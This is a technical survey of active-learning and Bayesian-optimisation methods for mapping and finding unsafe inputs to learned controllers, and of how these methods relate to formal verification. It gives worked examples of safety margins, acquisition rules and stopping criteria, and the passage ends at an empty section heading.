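# Active learning for finding unsafe inputs to learned controllers, and how it works with formal verification

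## Learned controllers, their input sets and what counts as unsafe

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observed state to an action. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and has its weights adjusted by a training algorithm to increase its reward. Researchers in that field call the trained function a policy. They have built policies for robot navigation, driving, power grids and aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong action can do real damage.

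Nobody writes down the rule that such a network follows, so reading the program does not reveal where it fails. Active learning looks for failures by running the controller on one input at a time and choosing each new input based on the results so far. Formal verification uses a program called a verifier, which reasons mathematically about every input in a region at once and tries to prove the whole region safe. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, divides the subject similarly, into sampling-based failure analysis and formal reachability methods. Both approaches need a bounded set of inputs and a precise definition of what counts as failure for each input.

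### What an input is

The word "input" has three meanings in this literature, and a safety claim about one of them does not carry over to the others.

An input can mean an observation, the list of numbers that goes into the network. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained robot controllers that take 17 numbers: 15 distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor) and two coordinates that locate the target. The network returns a forward speed and a turning speed. A tester can give it any 17 numbers, including combinations that no real room would produce, without needing a robot or a room.

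An input can also be a starting state, from which a simulator runs the controller and its surroundings together. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied an automatic braking system whose inputs include the car's initial speed and its initial distance from an obstacle. The learned part of their system is the image classifier that detects the obstacle, not the braking controller, but the inputs have the same form. The camera pictures are also inputs, and they make the input set very large, since a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values.

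The last meaning of "input" is the settings of a simulated scenario. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner on a two-lane highway. They varied the car's own speed from 5 to 25 m/s, the speed of the vehicle ahead from 0 to 20 m/s and the starting gap from 50 to 100 m, and later added sideways position, wind gusts and road friction. Their planner computes its actions by optimisation and is not a learned network, but a tester who only runs simulations would test both in the same way. The planner's own model of the road does not include wind or friction, so a scenario setting can be something the controller has no information about.

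Settings can also change during a run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats the input as a sequence of disturbances, one per time step, so the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the length of the run.

The input set is the bounded set of observations, starting states or scenario settings over which the controller must be safe. A safety claim covers only inputs within those bounds, so testing a planner at gaps of 50 to 100 m doesn't show whether it is safe at 40 m.

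### One action or a whole trajectory

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses one navigation task to distinguish two kinds of requirement. A robot's network takes lidar and goal features as input and scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score.

A step-wise property is a requirement on the single action chosen at a given input. With an obstacle directly ahead, the robot must not choose "forward", even if sensor noise shifts the readings a little. The input set here is a small box around the nominal readings. For any reading x in that box, a natural safety margin is

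m(x) = max(score of left, score of right) − score of forward.

A safety margin is a number computed for one input, positive if the requirement holds there and negative if it fails. If left scores 2.0, right 0.4 and forward 1.2, the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. Computing the margin takes one evaluation of the network and no simulator. The unsafe region is the part of the input set where the margin is negative.

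A closed-loop property is a requirement on the whole trajectory that controller and environment produce from a starting state. In the same navigation task it demands that no trajectory from the allowed starting states ever reaches a collision. The margin now has to summarise an entire run, and the usual choice is the worst moment:

m(s) = the smallest value, over the run that starts at s, of (distance to the obstacle − required distance).

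Dreossi and colleagues use a requirement of this form, and in one illustration the required distance is 5 metres. A run with a minimum distance of 7 metres has a margin of 2, and a run with a minimum distance of 4 metres has a margin of −1. Researchers who write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, call this margin the robustness of the trajectory.

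The choice of units can make this definition less useful. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The robustness at each moment is the larger of (horizontal separation − 500) and (vertical separation − 100). When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness is 2,500 whether one is 50 or 140 feet above the other. Corso and colleagues note that normalising the variables helps if the tester knows their ranges beforehand.

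A closed-loop margin takes more computation because a run of 300 steps needs 300 network evaluations, with a physics calculation between consecutive evaluations. It also covers only the simulated duration, while the requirement may have no time limit. Awasthi and colleagues describe each of their tests as an expensive simulation run. Trying eleven values for each of three settings took 1,331 runs. With six settings, the grid grew to 19,800 runs, even though most settings had fewer than eleven values.

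Verification also becomes harder. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a method for bounding the states that a network-controlled system can reach. It attributes the difficulty to the feedback loop, because tight bounds require tracking how the state variables depend on one another through both controller and environment over many time steps. If a verifier does not preserve those dependencies, its bounds become too wide, and the excess at one step feeds into the next.

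Proving the step-wise property everywhere is sometimes enough to rule out unsafe trajectories. Corsi and colleagues built a grid task called Jumping World in which each move has a fixed, known effect and four sensors report obstacles in the neighbouring cells. A policy that never moves towards a detected obstacle in this task never collides, so a proof about single actions is also a proof about trajectories. They could not do this for the lidar robot, and they checked a finite list of properties without claiming to cover every possible collision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at each time step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound.

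### Four questions about failure

Asking whether a controller is safe may mean asking whether it fails anywhere, where it fails, how often it fails, or whether a proof can rule out failure. Testing can answer only some of these questions.

Falsification means finding any input that makes the controller fail. One such input is enough to show that the controller is unsafe, without a verifier. But even after a thousand passing tests, the next one could fail.

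Finding out where the failures lie is a bigger task, because it means finding every input in the input set whose margin is negative. Samples can give a very good estimate of this set, but only a verifier can establish that every point inside an estimated boundary has a negative margin. Even a successful falsification tool does not provide such an estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the drawback of falsification methods as their tendency to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

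Estimating how often the controller fails requires a probability distribution over its inputs. Given that distribution, the failure probability can be estimated from samples, with some statistical error. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating this probability first, because the search also finds individual failures and makes it easy to pick out the most likely one. A verifier can compute the exact unsafe region in favourable cases, but getting the failure probability still requires weighting that region by how often its inputs occur.

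Formal verification, rather than testing, is used to prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues point out that complete coverage of a black box (a system that a tester can run but not look inside) may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. A proof requires the network's weights. Proving a closed-loop property also requires a model of the environment, and the result is only as good as that model. A verifier can also return "unknown" for a region instead of a proof. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for this kind of proof, and Marzari and colleagues still call scalability the main bottleneck for closed-loop properties.

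### Share of volume and frequency in use

How often a controller fails depends on which inputs are unsafe and on the operating distribution, the probabilities with which inputs occur in use. The unsafe share of the input set's volume treats every part of the set alike, so it can differ from the failure rate. A tiny unsafe region can matter a great deal if its inputs occur often, or hardly at all if they are rare.

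Corsi and colleagues ran each of their selected Jumping World controllers for 500 episodes, about 120,000 actions per controller, and recorded no collisions. Using their verification tool, they then found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input domain led to an unsafe action. If the inputs for those 120,000 actions had been drawn independently and uniformly from the same domain, a share of 0.05% would have produced about 60 unsafe actions. The inputs in the controllers' own runs were evidently far from uniform draws and must have stayed almost entirely outside the unsafe region.

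That is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Marzari and colleagues stress, a controller's actions shape the distribution of states it operates on. Retraining the controller, or moving it to a building with narrower corridors, can change that distribution and send the controller into regions that earlier runs never reached.

Volume has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the chosen bounds. In the three-setting grid of Awasthi and colleagues, 108 of 1,331 runs (8%) failed, either because the car left the road or because the planner found no solution. With the same planner, 6,894 of 19,800 runs (35%) failed in the six-setting grid. The larger grid included gale-force gusts and icy roads, and it gave a gale on ice the same weight as a calm day on dry asphalt. The spacing of the other settings also changed, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Neither is an estimate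 of how many real drives would end off the road.

A frequency estimate avoids that problem but requires a probability model of the inputs. Corso and colleagues say that such a model can come from expert knowledge or from data. Any error in the model carries over into the estimated failure rate.

### An unsafe box in a unit square

A toy problem illustrates the difficulty of finding rare failures. A vehicle approaches an obstacle, and each test is one simulated run that starts from a chosen distance to the obstacle and a chosen closing speed, the rate at which that distance shrinks. If we rescale both to run from 0 to 1, the input set is a unit square and each test starts from one point in it.

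Suppose the controller brakes in time everywhere except in a single box, 0.05 wide in distance and 0.04 high in closing speed. With distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, the box measures 5 m by 0.8 m/s. It covers 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 of the square, or 0.2% of the area. A learned controller can have such a box outside the short distances and high speeds where physical intuition puts the danger. Corsi and colleagues trained controllers that differed only in their random initial weights, and the unsafe inputs turned up in different places.

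The area of the box does not measure how often vehicles in use would enter it. They might enter it on one approach in twenty if it covers combinations of distance and speed that are common in traffic, or on one in a million if those combinations are unusual.

Now draw 1,000 test points uniformly at random. Each misses the box with probability 0.998, and the draws are independent, so

probability that all 1,000 miss = 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.135.

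The expected number of failures is two, yet about 13.5% of such test campaigns would find none. Bringing that chance below 1% takes 2,301 tests. Random tests that find no failures support a statistical bound on the size of the unsafe region, but they do not show that the region is empty.

A regular grid would do better than random testing here. Twenty distances by 25 speeds, evenly spaced, makes 500 tests, and no box of 0.05 by 0.04 can fit between the points. But this relies on knowing the shape of the failure in advance. An unsafe strip 0.01 wide and 0.2 high has the same area and can fit between two columns of the grid, while random testing is as likely to hit the strip as the box. Grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty values for each of six inputs would take 64 million runs.

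Random points and grids also waste information in a more basic way, because neither method uses the safety margins from the first 500 tests to place test 501. If the margin shrinks gradually towards the box, the tester can use a few small positive values to find the neighbourhood and place the next tests there. If the margin stays high right up to the edge and then drops, the earlier results don't help locate the box, and choosing tests actively gains much less.

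## Choosing the next test input to map the safety boundary

The boundary of the unsafe region is where the safety margin changes sign. A tester mapping this boundary can often run only a few hundred inputs, which active learning chooses in a loop.

The tester picks a small set of inputs, at random or evenly spread, runs the controller on each and records the margins. The tester then fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the margin at every untested input and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. A formula called the acquisition rule turns these predictions into a score for each untested input. The tester runs the controller on the input with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and scores the remaining inputs again. The loop ends when the test budget runs out or the map is accurate enough.

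Each round runs the controller only once and does all the scoring on the surrogate, so scoring tens of thousands of candidates is practical even when a single simulation takes minutes.

### What a Gaussian process assumes

The standard surrogate is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It starts with a wide range of possible margin functions, and each test result lowers the probability of those that fit it poorly. At an untested input x, the possible margins follow a bell curve whose mean μ(x) is the predicted margin and whose standard deviation σ(x) is the uncertainty.

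How far one result reaches depends on the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the margins at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. This kernel assumes that the margin varies smoothly, and at a similar rate everywhere in the input set. If y lists the measured margins, K holds the kernel values between tested inputs, kₓ holds those between x and the tested inputs, and s is the standard deviation of any noise in the measurements, then

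μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

With a single noise-free test, these formulas simplify to μ = k·y and σ = √(1 − k²). Suppose that test gave a margin of 0.9 and the length scale is 0.2. At a distance of 0.1 from the tested input, the kernel is 0.88, so the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.79 with an uncertainty of 0.47. At a distance of 0.4, it predicts 0.12 with an uncertainty of 0.99, which is almost what it would predict with no test.

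For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty σ depends on which inputs the tester has tried, not on the margins y measured there. An undiscovered pocket of failures therefore does not raise σ nearby.

The results do affect σ indirectly, because testers usually estimate the length scale from them. In *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) complain that most earlier work on verification with Gaussian processes barely mentions this choice or assumes that the right values are known. Testers don't know how fast the margin varies until they run simulations. Quindlen and colleagues' method picks the settings that make the observed margins most probable. It uses a separate length scale for each input, so an input with little influence on the margin also has little influence on the predictions.

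### Scoring the candidates

Take three untested inputs with these predictions:

- A has μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, so it is almost certainly safe.
- B has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, which gives it a 75% chance of being safe.
- C has μ = −0.8 and σ = 0.6, which gives it a 9% chance.

The simplest rule is to test the input with the largest σ, which is C. This suits a tester who wants good predictions of the margin everywhere, but it does not account for how close an input is to the boundary. Another rule is to test the input with the smallest |μ|, which is B. Because this rule leaves out uncertainty, it would select B even if earlier tests nearby had left almost no doubt about the margin there.

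The straddle rule combines the two numbers:

score = 1.96σ − |μ|.

The factor 1.96 comes from the 95% interval of a bell curve. The score is positive exactly when the interval μ ± 1.96σ contains zero. A scores −0.70, B scores 0.39 and C scores 0.38, so straddle picks B. If C's uncertainty were 0.61 instead of 0.60, it would pick C.

Choosing B makes sense if the aim is to locate the boundary. The sign of the margin there is uncertain, so the result will probably shift the estimated boundary nearby. A test at C would most likely confirm a failure that the surrogate already predicts. But the predicted margin could be furthest from the truth at C, so C is the better test if you want to know how badly the controller fails, or if you distrust the surrogate where there are few tests.

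Level-set estimation uses the same intervals to classify inputs as testing proceeds. (The level set is the set of inputs where a function equals a threshold, here a margin of zero.) The tester labels an input safe once its whole interval lies above zero, or unsafe once the whole interval lies below, and then drops it from the pool. With the factor 1.96, A's interval runs from 0.70 to 1.10, so A leaves the pool as safe, while B and C stay. The tester then scores each remaining input by how far its interval extends above zero or below zero, whichever distance is smaller, and tests the input with the highest score next. In a single round these scores are the same as straddle's. Over many rounds they differ, because level-set estimation keeps only the overlap of all the intervals an input has had so far.

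Quindlen and colleagues score each input by how uncertain the sign of its margin is. They compute the probability P that the margin is positive and take the classification entropy, −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 when P is 0.5 and 0 when the sign is certain. B scores 0.82 and C scores 0.44, so entropy separates them much more clearly than straddle does. In a noise-free system, one test removes all the entropy at the tested input, so testing the highest-scoring input gives the largest local reduction. In three case studies, they report up to a 50% improvement in prediction error over earlier techniques.

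All these rules score a candidate using only the prediction at that input. But a test also changes the predictions for nearby inputs, and a test in the middle of a broad unclassified area might classify many inputs at once. A rule that maximises the expected gain in classified volume accounts for this by computing how a test at each candidate would change the intervals everywhere else. It then picks the candidate expected to add the most inputs to the safe set.

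*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) used such a rule to find how accurate a vision system must be to keep a pendulum upright. The two inputs were the sizes of the errors in the measured angle and speed, and a setting counted as safe if fewer than 10% of runs failed. Brute force took 10,000 runs at each of 441 settings. The Gaussian process found most of the safe settings after 5,000 runs in total and labelled no unsafe setting safe. The drawback is that looking ahead for every candidate takes a very large amount of computation, according to *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

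### When the same input can pass or fail

Wind gusts or sensor noise can make one run pass and the next run from the same input fail, so the map must show each input's probability of passing. *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) assumes that repeated runs at one input give normally distributed margins, with a mean that depends on the input and a standard deviation s that is the same everywhere. The surrogate estimates the mean from one run per input, which takes far fewer runs than testing each input many times to count passes.

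If Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the predicted pass probability is Φ(μ / √(σ² + s²)). Its variance measures how wrong the prediction might be. By Chebyshev's inequality, a variance of 0.01 means that the chance of being off by 0.25 or more is at most 16%. The exact variance has no simple formula, so Quindlen and colleagues approximate it by

V ≈ σ² · exp(−μ²/s²) / (2πs²)

and test the input where one more run would reduce V the most. That reduction is V · σ² / (σ² + s²).

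Under this rule, the best choice depends on the noise. B is slightly better than C when s = 0.5, but C is much better when s = 1, because heavy noise leaves the pass probability uncertain even when the mean margin is far from zero.

| Rule | A | B | C | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest σ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | C |
| Smallest \|μ\| | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| Straddle | −0.70 | 0.39 | 0.38 | B |
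| Classification entropy | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 | B |
| Reduction in V, s = 0.5 (thousandths) | 0.01 | 12.9 | 10.5 | B |
| Reduction in V, s = 1 (thousandths) | 0.01 | 1.1 | 8.0 | C |

The approximation can be very inaccurate when the noise is small. With s = 0.2, it gives a variance of practically zero at C, while a direct calculation gives about 0.06. Quindlen and colleagues advise care when putting V into Chebyshev's inequality, and they use V to rank inputs.

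The researchers tested the rule on three conventional controllers. None was a neural network, but the loop would treat a network the same way. The first was an adaptive controller that had to keep a system within one unit of a reference path for 40 seconds while two physical parameters varied. The candidates were a grid of 40,401 parameter pairs. Each campaign started with 50 simulations and added batches of 10 until it reached 450. The researchers repeated the comparison from 100 random starting sets. The rule's average error in the predicted pass probability was 29% lower than that of the smallest-|μ| rule, 31% lower than that of the largest-σ rule and 35% lower than that of random sampling.

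This test suited the method because the reference answer used the same form of noise that the surrogate assumes. To build that answer, the team fitted normal distributions to the raw simulation data and averaged their variance over the grid.

In the second study, four drones had to complete fire-surveillance tasks in varying wind, and the new rule lowered the error by 10 to 20%. In the third study, an aircraft autopilot had to stay within 55 feet of its starting altitude, with four varying inputs and 937,692 candidate settings. The new rule beat random sampling and largest σ by 27%, but barely beat smallest |μ|. The turbulence was mild, so the pass probability changed only where the mean margin was close to zero, and smallest |μ|, which samples near the predicted boundary, did almost as well.

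The variance V also helped identify where the surrogate was wrong. When Quindlen and colleagues removed the 5% of inputs with the highest V from the first study, the average error over the remaining inputs fell by 12 to 22%, depending on the sampling rule. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the surrogate's stated probabilities are correct.

### Mapping from pass or fail alone

Some tests return no margin at all. A runway detector either finds the runway in an image or misses it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Moss and colleagues, handles such systems by fitting a Gaussian process to transformed 0/1 results and squeezing its output through an S-shaped curve. The outcome is a predicted failure score f(x) between 0 and 1, with the boundary at 0.5. In each round the method runs one test from each of three acquisition rules:

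- Uncertainty exploration picks the input with the largest σ(x), to cover the input set.
- Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x), where the first term peaks at f = 0.5.
- Failure region sampling draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how often inputs occur in use.

The first two scores are also weighted by how often an input occurs in use, and this weight fades over successive rounds. The search therefore starts with the parts of the boundary that vehicles are likely to meet and spreads to the rest later. The method uses this weighting because its main purpose is to estimate a failure rate.

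Moss and colleagues tried every combination of the rules on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions to see what each rule contributes. They gave each combination 90 tests and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The map from exploration alone matched the truth on 98.0% of the input set, compared with 96.0% for boundary refinement alone and 97.8% for all three rules together.

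The baseline for those percentages is roughly 95%, because about 5% of uniformly random tests failed in a separate comparison on the same problem, and a map that called everything safe would be right about the rest. Boundary refinement alone hardly improved on that. It only sharpens boundaries it has already found, so it can use all its tests on one failure region and miss the other. Its estimate of the failure rate was off by 94%, compared with 4% for the three rules together. The differences among the better maps are too small to rank them on five seeds.

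With 999 tests, the combined method's map of the two squares matched the truth to the reported precision, while random and evenly spread designs scored between 98.9 and 99.4%. All the designs used the same surrogate, so the gain came from the choice of tests.

The team then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images, varying the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Of 999 tests, 571 were misses, and they fell into several separate regions. The same number of tests drawn from the assumed operating distribution would have produced about six misses. Nobody knows the detector's true boundary, so the map's accuracy has not been measured.

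### When to stop

Quindlen's and Moss's teams both stopped after a fixed number of tests, which is easy to plan but doesn't show how good the map is. Level-set estimation has a more natural stopping point, when every input has been classified. However, an interval around a margin of zero always contains zero, no matter how narrow it gets. Inputs very close to the boundary can therefore delay stopping indefinitely, so a usable stopping rule needs a tolerance.

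Ngo and colleagues build one into the acquisition rule:

score = σ / max(ε, |μ|).

The tolerance ε is a margin so small that the tester doesn't care whether it is positive or negative. Without it, the search could get stuck retesting an input almost exactly on the boundary. With ε = 0.1, B scores 1.5 and C scores 0.75.

The tester uses the interval μ ± βσ to classify inputs, as in level-set estimation. Once the highest score in the input set has dropped to 1/β, every input that is still unclassified has |μ| ≤ ε and βσ ≤ ε, so its true margin lies within 2ε of zero with the interval's coverage probability. For 95% intervals, β is 1.96 and the loop can stop once the highest score falls to 0.51. B and C both score above that, so testing would continue.

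Ngo and colleagues also prove how many tests are enough. With T tests the condition is

T / γ_T ≥ β²C₁ / ε², where C₁ = 2 / ln(1 + 1/s²).

The quantity γ_T is the most information that any T tests could provide about the margin function. It depends on the kernel and grows with T. For a tolerance of 0.1, a noise level of 0.1 and β = 1.96, the right-hand side is about 166, so the guarantee would need about 1,660 tests if γ_T were 10. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the right-hand side. The theorem also requires the latest top score to be the lowest so far, a condition described in the paper as stricter than necessary.

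The guarantee's probability applies to each input separately, so a map that meets the 95% standard could still be wrong on several per cent of the input set. The guarantee also holds only if the margin is the kind of function that the kernel describes.

It does have one clear advantage over older methods, which classify only the points of a grid. Ngo and colleagues point out that the right grid spacing is hard to choose in advance for a black box. With a spacing of 0.1, a grid could miss the toy problem's unsafe box even if every grid point were classified.

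### A length scale that is too long

If the earlier single test, with its margin of 0.9, is at the centre of the unit square and the length scale is 1 instead of 0.2, the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.83 with an uncertainty of 0.38 at a distance of 0.4. The 95% interval, from 0.08 to 1.58, excludes zero. The surrogate therefore labels every input within 0.4 of the test as safe, which is about half of the square, based on one test.

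The loop has trouble correcting the surrogate when its prediction for an area is wrong but has low uncertainty. The acquisition rules stop choosing tests there, and only a test there could expose the error. If the first few dozen results happen to vary smoothly, the estimated length scale will be long, and the loop can miss a small unsafe box between the tested inputs.

Katz and colleagues chose the length scale for their Gaussian process by grid search. They concede that this makes its results look better than they should, because such a search would be impractical on larger problems. They also developed an alternative that estimates a separate length scale at each candidate setting. It pools the pass and fail counts of neighbouring settings only to the extent that the data show they behave alike. The estimated length scales were short where the failure probability changed quickly and long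 where it was nearly constant or changed steadily. On the pendulum and on an aircraft collision-avoidance task with three settings, more than 95% of the settings the method labelled safe were safe, in line with its stated confidence.

This check required brute-force answers, which were available for both problems. Without them, a tester can reserve some tests for random inputs in areas that the surrogate predicts are safe, where a single failure would prove the map wrong.

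### Margins that jump

A step-wise margin based on a network's scores normally changes continuously with the input, but a closed-loop margin may jump. A tiny change in the starting state can make a controller that chooses between "forward", "left" and "right" switch its choice. One run might then pass the obstacle with two metres to spare while another, from almost the same starting state, hits it.

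A surrogate places the boundary where its predicted margin crosses zero, but a margin that jumps from 2 to −1 never equals zero. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, identify this as the basic problem with regression on discontinuous outputs. A smooth surrogate replaces the jump with a ramp. If the margin is 2 at position 0.40 and −1 at 0.50, a straight ramp crosses zero near 0.47, whether the real jump is at 0.41 or at 0.49. More tests eventually close the gap, but until then the surrogate can misclassify inputs between the jump and the crossing with high confidence.

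A rougher kernel helps. Moss and colleagues use Matérn 1/2, in which correlation falls off with distance r as exp(−r/ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale. At a distance of 0.1 from a lone test, with a length scale of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the squared exponential. Predictions for untested inputs are therefore less certain, and the tester has to run more tests.

The other option is to learn only the pass/fail labels instead of predicting the margin. *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) trains a classifier on these labels and chooses the tests expected to change it most. The method works with any source of labels, including a human judge. Betti and colleagues fit a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both labels, and report that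 it outperforms Gaussian process regression on simulators with discontinuous outputs.

Discarding the margins gives a near miss and a comfortable pass the same label, so the results no longer show when a failure is nearby. The classifier also needs at least one failure before it has a boundary to refine. Betti and colleagues start their two-dimensional tests with ten points, which is enough when both sides of the boundary cover a good share of the square. Ten random points would have only a 2% chance of hitting the toy problem's unsafe box. When the unsafe region is this small, finding a first failure calls for rules that search for failures rather than boundaries.

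### Batches that cluster

Simulations often run in parallel, so testers like to choose several inputs at a time, say ten. Taking the ten inputs with the highest scores tends to select close neighbours, because nearby inputs have similar predictions, and most of the runs are then redundant.

With a Gaussian process, the tester can keep the inputs in a batch from clustering with little extra computation, because σ does not depend on the test results. After choosing the first input, the tester can update σ as if that test had already happened, leave μ unchanged, and score the pool again. The scores around the chosen input drop, so the next choice lands elsewhere. Quindlen and colleagues instead draw 1,000 candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, then select the batch with a determinantal point process, a random selection method that makes similar candidates unlikely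 to appear together.

Classifiers need such a remedy even more. Betti and colleagues compared several sampling rules on two-dimensional boundaries of increasing waviness, repeating each comparison from 200 starting sets. They measured the largest gap between the true boundary and the estimated one. On the two wavier boundaries, repeatedly testing the points closest to the current estimate gave a worse result than random sampling because it missed whole stretches of the boundary. Their own method, which moves candidates along the estimated boundary and then picks a well-spread batch, performed best overall, but random sampling beat every other method in the early rounds on the waviest boundary. They suggest taking a larger initial sample before active selection when testers expect a boundary this complicated.

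## Searching for failures instead of mapping the boundary

Falsification doesn't need an accurate boundary. It searches directly for inputs with low margins and can stop at the first negative margin, which saves tests but leaves safe regions and any other failure regions unexplored.

### Minimising the margin

Bayesian optimisation can use the same kind of surrogate as boundary mapping, with a different acquisition rule. The tester computes a pessimistic margin for each candidate,

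score = μ − κσ,

and runs the candidate with the lowest score. The factor κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 1.96, the three candidates from the previous section score 0.70 (A), −0.39 (B) and −1.98 (C), so the next test is C. The straddle rule chose B, but a search for failures prefers C, which has a 91% chance of failing.

Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, adapted this rule to requirements with several parts. One of their examples is a drone that must stay below 3 metres whenever its battery is below 30%. In other words, the battery must be above 30% or the altitude below 3 metres. If b is the battery level and h the altitude, the margin is

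m = max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

When a specification joins two conditions with "or", its margin is the larger of their two margins, and with "and" it is the smaller. Each condition's margin may vary smoothly with the input, but the combined margin has a kink wherever the two cross, and a smooth surrogate fits kinks badly. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each condition's margin, compute a pessimistic margin from each, and combine these with the same max and min. For example, pessimistic margins of −0.5 and 0.3 combine to 0.3 under "or" and −0.5 under "and".

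They tried this on the function max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10, which is negative on only about 1.6% of the range. With separate surrogates, the search converged to the minimum after about 5 steps in all 15 trials. With one surrogate for the whole function, it took more than 35 steps, and in 5 trials it never reached the minimum.

The difference also appeared with learned controllers. In a simulated task of a car climbing a hill, Ghosh and colleagues varied five settings, gave each method 200 runs, and repeated the comparison ten times. For one controller, the worst margin found averaged −0.54 with separate surrogates, −0.39 with a single surrogate and −0.04 with random sampling. The single surrogate still found fewer failures than random sampling, because it fitted the margin so poorly that the search went to the wrong places.

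### Learning from weaker agents

Minimising the margin works only if tests return a margin. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two tasks in which each test returned only pass or fail. A simulated humanoid had to stay standing, and a simulated racing car had to avoid the walls. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to train a failure predictor on that agent would have taken more episodes than training the agent itself.

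Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training records contained their starting poses and outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these records to predict failure from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise added to the actions. To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses from the operating distribution and ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this with fresh poses until the agent fell.

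The predictor can be useful even if its estimate of how often the final agent fails is badly wrong. Suppose the failure probability at input x is g(x) · h, where g(x) is how hard the input is and h is how weak the agent is. An error of a factor of 1,000 in h rescales every prediction equally, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. But g must carry over from the weaker agents, so the predictor is of little use if the final agent fails in ways that they did not.

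In these 2018 experiments, with five agents per task, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the car. The median speed-ups were 3,100-fold and 198-fold in episodes, and 61-fold and 27-fold in computing time, including the time to train the predictor. Drawing a tenth as many candidates per test raised the median number of episodes to 173 and 23, so strong selection helped when the goal was to find a single failure.

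### Steering a trajectory

Sensitivity-guided search predicts how a trajectory moves when its starting state moves. If ξ(x₀, t) is the state that a run from x₀ reaches at time t, the sensitivity to a shift v in the starting state is

Φ(x₀, v, t) = ξ(x₀ + v, t) − ξ(x₀, t).

*NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) trains a neural network on pairs of neighbouring trajectories to estimate how the initial state must change to move the state at time t in a given direction.

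The tester picks a target state inside the unsafe set, simulates one run and measures the gap between the run and the target at time t. The network then predicts a change to the initial state that should close a fraction s of this gap. After p such steps, the tester simulates a run from the changed initial state and measures the gap again, which keeps prediction errors from accumulating. If the predictions were perfect, the gap at each new simulation would be 1 − sp times the previous one. With s = 0.1 and p = 5, the gap would halve each time, so shrinking it from 0.39 to 0.004 would take seven simulations. The actual search on one three-dimensional benchmark also took seven.

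Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 20 systems with neural network controllers and up to six state variables. The average search used 4 to 17 simulations, depending on the system, and ended with 0.3 to 3.9% of the original gap. An earlier method, NeuralExplorer, used 10 to 30 simulations and left 4.3 to 22.5%. These counts exclude the 440 simulations that produced the training data for each system, so the method is worthwhile mainly when a tester wants to run many searches.

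It also depends on nearby starting states leading to nearby trajectories. The convergence proof requires the network's relative error to be smaller than the smallest factor by which the system stretches distances divided by the largest. If the system can halve the distance between two runs in one place and multiply it by 10 in another, the error must stay below 5%. Goyal and colleagues warn that convergence can fail badly in chaotic systems. A controller that jumps between discrete actions can violate the same assumption.

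### A second learner that chooses the disturbances

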